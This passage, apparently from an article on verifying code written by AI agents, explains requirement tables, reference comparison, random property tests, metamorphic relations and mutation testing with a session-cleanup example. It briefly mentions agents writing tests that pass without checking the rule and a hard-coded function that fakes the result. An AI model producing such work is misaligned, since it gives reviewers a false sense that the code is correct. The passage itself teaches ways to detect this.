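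The list contains only what somebody thought of, so it won't reveal an omission in the requirements. A filled-in row can also mislead. An agent might write `test_keeps_pinned_sessions` with a two-day-old pinned session, which would survive even without the rule.

A reviewer can test each row by deliberately breaking the code that implements the requirement. If removing `and not session.pinned` doesn't make the linked test fail, the row is wrong.

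### Comparison with a reference implementation

If a trusted program already does the same job, a script can run it and the new one on the same inputs and report any differences, so nobody has to work out the expected values. This suits rewrites and ports, such as the table libraries that agents rebuilt for Angular, which passed their own unit tests even though they lacked some behaviours.

Hamidi and colleagues found their 73,785 faulty programs in this way, but their study shows a weakness of the method. Half of the programs came from task descriptions that the researchers deliberately made worse, for example by leaving out details. A model given such a description might make a sensible choice that differs from the reference, and the comparison would count it as a fault.

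New features usually have no reference, and an older program may have the same gap as the new one. If the website had a cleanup script from before users could pin sessions, both the script and the agent's function would delete pinned sessions, so their outputs would match on every list. Having a second model write the reference avoids that problem, but two models can misunderstand the same sentence.

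### Random inputs and stated properties

A team can also write down properties that must hold for any input, then check them on a large number of random ones:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    sessions = random_sessions(now)
    before = list(sessions)
    removed = delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)
    assert removed == len(before) - len(sessions)
    assert all(s in sessions for s in before if s.pinned)
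```

The first assertion requires the returned number to match the number of sessions removed, and the second requires every pinned session to remain. The agent's function fails as soon as a random list contains an old pinned session. The hard-coded version fails too, because it returns 2 even for a list with one session.

But a function consisting of `return 0` passes, because neither property requires it to delete anything. The test needs two more properties, one checking that no unpinned sessions older than 30 days are left and another checking that newer ones remain.

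The random lists matter as much as the properties. Sessions are unpinned by default, so if `random_sessions` never sets `pinned`, the second assertion has nothing to check and passes 1,000 times.

Properties can also describe how a result should change when the input changes, a relationship called a metamorphic relation. For example, pinning one old session should reduce the number deleted by one. The agent's function violates this relation, and a test can detect this without specifying the correct number for any particular list. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 19% of the work on generating oracles with language models uses such relations, while 58% uses ordinary assertions. These figures don't measure how often either kind catches missing behaviour.

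Random inputs rarely hit exact boundaries. If each list has four sessions with ages spread evenly over 60 days, to the nearest second, the chance that any of the 4,000 sessions is exactly 30 days old is less than one in a thousand. A function with `>=` instead of `>` would almost certainly pass. Mutation testing would reveal this gap because the `>=` mutant of a correct function would survive.
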